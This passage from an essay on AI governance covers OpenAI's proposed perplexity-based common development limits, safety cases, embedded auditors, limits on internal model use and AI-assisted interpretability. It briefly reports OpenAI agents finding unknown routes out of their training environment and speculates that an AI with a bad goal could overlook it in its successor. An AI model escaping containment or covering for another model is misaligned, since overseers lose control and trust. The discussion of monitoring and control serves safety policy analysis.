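Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has made the proposal closest to Bailey's conclusion. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with 'perplexity' as key safety metric* reports that on 22 November he suggested developers agree on common limits and not cross them until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". One such milestone would be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Once developers reached it, they could continue to the next limit, so understanding would have to come first at each stage.

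Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Its logarithm is the average surprise per token over N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower scores mean better predictions. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki expects more between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. If the scores use natural logarithms, 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, meaning the model would be as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

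The measure is hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total surprise of 91. The model that splits the passage into 130 tokens scores 0.70 per token, while the one that splits it into 182 scores 0.50 and seems far closer to any limit. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would fix this particular problem.

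A more serious objection is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, including the shift to models that reason at length. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed all of that progress. Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements, but he has not yet specified them or said how good a successor to today's monitors would have to be.

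Developers would also need a way to argue that a model is ready. Pachocki wants shared norms for testing safety cases by the time such models are first used. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a regulator does not have to show that an opaque model is dangerous. In his November essay, Amodei proposes a similar check at an earlier stage. Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and regulators could block either step.

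A safety case for the self-driving car could rest on a fence around the test track, without explaining how the car's neural network works. Likewise, a developer could argue that a model in training has no route to the internet. But OpenAI's agents found routes that its staff had not known about. People therefore have to look for flaws in the argument as hard as the model might, and some of them should not work for the developer.

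The 2025 paper *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* recommends that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train, test and assure their systems, even as AI takes over this work. People could do this now, because it concerns the process around the network, which people design. Most of the mistakes before the Hugging Face break-in were in this kind of process.

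### Outside audits

Embedded evaluators would have much the same access to a company's internal operations as an employee. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, and could examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match the commitment. An evaluator at OpenAI in June 2026 could have questioned the decision to carry on after the first alarm, even without knowing how to interpret the model's neurons.

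Outside inspection by METR and Redwood Research has already found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, which the two groups announced on the day the company resumed training. But thezvi writes that companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would restrain a company determined to satisfy only the letter of the law, and notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 alongside its own internal policy.

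Much depends on what happens after an auditor objects. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies agreed to internal controls and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, so the companies need not stop when an auditor objects. Amodei's proposed legislation would make testing and auditing compulsory and let regulators block a release or a training run. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, which would leave room for measures on outside audits such as Illinois's SB 315.

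### Limits on where opaque systems may be used

In some fields, AI models already have to be understandable before they can be used. Amodei's 2025 essay gives the example of mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions, which rules out opaque models. Little is lost, because lenders have understandable alternatives, and the rule protects applicants now, without waiting for interpretability research. Applying the same rule to AI that drafts letters would sacrifice far more of the technology's benefits and protect hardly anyone.

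Restrictions on customers don't limit how developers use their own models, so Amodei's November proposal adds a restriction on internal use. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a much more capable new model could not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shorter period. Still, the limit applies where an unnoticed fault could do the most lasting damage, because a model that helps train its successor can pass the fault on.

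### AI systems that study AI systems

The waiting period has an exception for safety work, so a new model could spend those weeks looking for flaws in itself or in other models. AI might also help people understand it sooner by speeding up interpretability and alignment research. AI systems already label features and question other models in audits.

How much time this saves depends on how much of the work people still have to do. Suppose that a research programme would take people T years, that they must do a share c of it themselves, mainly checking, and that AI does the rest ten times as fast. The programme then takes

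T × (c + (1 − c)/10)

If people do 20% of the work, the five to ten years in Amodei's bet fall to between 1.4 and 2.8, and an extra year or two would nearly be enough. If people do half, the programme takes between 2.8 and 5.5 years. Even if AI did its half instantly, the human half would still take between 2.5 and 5 years.

The results are worth having only if they are checked, though a developer could save time by skipping the checks. The AI investigators in *AuditBench* and at METR were often unreliable, and an AI system with a bad goal might also have a reason to overlook the same goal in its successor.

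People can check some explanations without trusting the system that wrote them. If an AI system claims that a direction in a driving model's activations makes the car brake for children, engineers can remove that direction and see whether the car still brakes for them. They can also plant faults in test models and count how many the AI finds. These checks are much weaker for a claim that a model contains no dangerous goal, because there is nothing to remove and planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

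Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up with the gains it could bring to pretraining. He thinks a rapid series of pretraining advances could begin as soon as 2027. Improvements in pretraining are easy to check because researchers can measure a drop in perplexity within days. There is no comparable score for explanations of how a model works, so AI that does research may widen the existing gap between what models can do and how well people understand them.
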